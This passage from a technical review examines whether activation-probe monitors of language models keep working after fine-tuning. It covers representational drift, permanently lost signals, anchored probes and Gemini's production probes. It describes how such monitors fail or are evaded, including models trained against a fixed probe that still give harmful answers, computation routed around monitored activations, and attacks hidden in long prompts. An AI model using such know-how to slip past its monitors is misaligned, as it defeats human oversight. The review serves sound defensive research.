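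The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. Part of the turn was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's output. Measuring the angle is therefore a poor substitute for testing the monitor.

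The probe's position might explain why these results differ from Duan's. Duan's probes read the last token of a prompt in chat format, and Loos and Eberle found that the effects of fine-tuning concentrate on the markers between turns. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text and chose the best layer for each model. No experiment has varied these choices in isolation, so this explanation is a guess.

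A probe that mainly responds to alarming words will also keep working in any version of the model that represents those words, which is less reassuring. Tsatsos's probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC on the prompts with matched wording, but by 0.03 to 0.20 on an independent set, so some of them had learned little beyond the wording.

### A signal that moved and a signal that is gone

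Successful realignment shows that the updated activations still contain information about the property. Duan also trained fresh probes in 42 cells, and they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. This is good evidence that fine-tuning mostly caused representational drift, at least for these updates and properties. Duan describes the study as "behavioral, not mechanistic", and it doesn't examine how the models used the information.

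It also doesn't show what happens when a model's new route no longer computes the quantity the probe reads. Suppose a model gives a false answer by recalling the true one and then replacing it, and a probe detects the conflict between the two. After fine-tuning, the model might recall the false answer directly. Its output would be the same, but there would be no conflict to detect, and no map from the new activations to the old ones could restore it.

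All four of Duan's monitors detect properties of the prompt. A model has to represent what a request says, whichever route it takes to the answer, so these signals are among the least likely to disappear. A monitor for how the model reaches its answer, such as one for deception, is more likely to fail when the route changes.

No published experiment appears to test this case directly. The closest, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), separates drift in the encoding from real loss of information in small transformers trained on simple made-up stories. During ordinary continued training, old probes for facts in the story fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps. A map fitted without labels restored them in all nine cases, as in Duan's repairs. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so the encoding had also stretched or skewed.

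Dingeto then added a training objective that pushed each activation towards a simplified reconstruction of itself. Fresh probes failed too, although the model predicted text as well as before. A monitor can therefore lose its signal permanently even when ordinary performance doesn't change. But the model may not have needed those facts where the probe read them, so the result doesn't show a new route to the same behaviour.

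A second experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can also remove a readable signal. Dingeto gave Pythia-160M extra training so that probes could tell which of 64 chosen words had occurred in the recent text. Probes newly trained on the resulting model reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. After further training without the extra objective, new probes reached only 0.83 to 0.85 at 250 steps and 0.79 to 0.81 at 2,000 steps, close to the score for a model that had never had the extra training. This was a single run, and Dingeto had added the lost signal artificially. Dingeto acknowledges that a model could route its computation around the activations a monitor reads, but did not test this.

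A probe may find some trace of a property even in a model that never learned it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tests whether image classifiers have forgotten one of ten classes. Fresh probes recognised that class 98.2% of the time in the original model and 45.1% of the time in a model retrained to serve as the standard for forgetting. The lower figure is still far above the 10% expected from guessing. The classifier was supposed to lose the behaviour along with the signal, so this isn't a mechanism shift.

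Training a model against a monitor can change the monitor's reading without changing the model's behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to lower the score of a harmfulness probe. When the probe stayed fixed, the models' activations moved across its boundary, but the models still gave harmful answers. When the probe was refitted repeatedly during training, harmful answers became much less common, and a fresh probe could still detect harmfulness afterwards. A low score from a fixed probe is therefore poor evidence of safety if the model was trained against that probe. It also doesn't show that the model is using a new route, because the activations may only have shifted past the boundary.

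### Probes built from distances to known examples

If updates mainly move the encoding, a probe could avoid the problem by reading how inputs relate to one another. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose several hundred fixed examples, called *anchors*, and describe each new input by its angle to every anchor. If u and v are the activations for the input and an anchor, the angle is

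arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)).

If the anchors are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a new input at (1, 1) is at 45° to each. If another model rotates everything by 90°, the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the input is at (−1, 1), still at 45° to each anchor. A probe that reads only these angles can therefore work in either model. It can also work in a model with a different number of neurons, since it always receives one number per anchor. The angles do change if the other model stretches some directions more than others. The main version of the method joins the activations from all layers before calculating the angles, so nobody has to match layers between models.

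Bakker and Louizos trained such probes on one model and used them, without retraining, on others. They measured how much performance carried over by comparing AUCs after subtracting the 0.5 expected from chance. In predicting whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct, transferred probes averaged 0.780 and probes trained on the target model averaged 0.818, so the share that carried over was 0.280/0.318, or 88%. The share was 91% for identifying the correct answer to trivia questions and 85% for detecting unsafe replies. Ordinary probes performed at chance on trivia when transferred between two models of the same size.

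Some transfers failed even though the target model still encoded the property. On the mathematics task, the transferred probe had an AUC of 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but a probe trained on that model reached 0.787. On questions about common misconceptions, probes from every other model performed near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on it worked well. These models may represent correctness differently, or they may judge it by a different route, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

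Bakker and Louizos also tested anchored probes after updates. They trained them on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B to recognise unsafe prompts, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals:

| Change in AUC after fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary probes, one layer each | −0.08 to −0.10 | −0.05 to −0.08 |
| Anchored probes, one layer each | −0.04 to −0.07 | −0.07 to −0.13 |
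| Anchored probes, six layers together | −0.03 to −0.04 | −0.001 to −0.012 |

The ordinary probes lost far more than Duan's refusal monitor usually did, although both used the same prompts and Duan also tested the 7B model. A monitor that still works after one fine-tuning run can therefore fail after another.

The anchored probes that combined six layers clearly did best, but immunity to rotation can't be the main reason. Anchored probes are immune only if developers also run the anchors through the updated model, and the results in the table use the anchors' old activations. Updating the anchors made little difference to the six-layer probes after 256 examples and made them worse after 512. Much of the benefit may come from combining layers, since anchored probes that read a single layer did worse than ordinary ones on the 7B model. A fairer comparison would give an ordinary probe all six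 layers too.

### Monitors in production

The main appeal of probes is that they add very little computation, because they read activations the model computes anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that they need about a million times less compute than a medium-sized language model used as the monitor.

Google DeepMind has put probes into versions of Gemini that serve the public. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors on validation data, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten extra points of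 missed attacks. An update to Gemini that shifts the probe's scores would upset this balance even if it left the AUC unchanged.

Their tests changed the inputs rather than the model. The most striking failure was on very long prompts, where a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of hidden attacks, because a few suspicious tokens hardly affect the average of several hundred thousand. The probe they selected uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens instead, and it missed 3%. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so training a new probe this way after every model update would be expensive.

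They also combined a probe with a language model in a *cascade*. The system accepts inputs with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to the language model. When about 8% of inputs went to the language model, the cascade made fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide.

A cascade can still fail when its probe is stale. Suppose the system in the two-dimensional example accepts prompts that score below 1 and sends those that score from 1 to 3 to the language model. The shift raises the share of harmful prompts scoring below 1 from about 0.1% to half, and the system accepts these without sending them to the language model.

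### A routine for revalidating a monitor

Duan recommends rechecking monitors after every fine-tuning run and spot-checking them after quantisation. Developers who also want to know *why* a monitor failed could work through these steps in order:

1. **Save what the later tests need.** Before the update, store the old model's activations on a large set of unlabelled prompts, or keep the old model. Set aside labelled prompts for testing, including long ones and harmless ones that sound harmful.
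2. **Test the old probe at its old threshold.** Count the misses and false alarms on the labelled prompts. This catches any failure that affects them, but doesn't identify the cause.
3. **Calculate the AUC.** If the error rates have changed but the AUC hasn't, the scores have shifted. Choose a new threshold and check it on prompts that played no part in choosing it.
4. **If the AUC has fallen, realign the activations without labels.** If this restores the AUC, the signal has moved and a map can bring it back. Check the threshold again.
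5. **If realignment fails, train fresh probes at every layer.** Luo and colleagues did this when they tested whether a model had forgotten old rules, and took the best result from any layer. A success means that the information survived in a place or form that the map missed.
6. **If the fresh probes fail too, look for another signal.** The property may be gone, or the model may encode it in a way that linear probes can't read. Try a non-linear probe, and let a monitor that reads the text take over in the meantime.
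7. **Whatever the earlier results, collect new examples of the harmful behaviour from the updated model.** The old examples may all rely on the old route. If the probe catches those but misses the new ones, the model may have found a route that bypasses the signal.
8. **Ablate the probe's direction in both versions.** If this used to change the behaviour and no longer does, the model may have stopped relying on a signal that the probe can still read, or a backup may have taken over.
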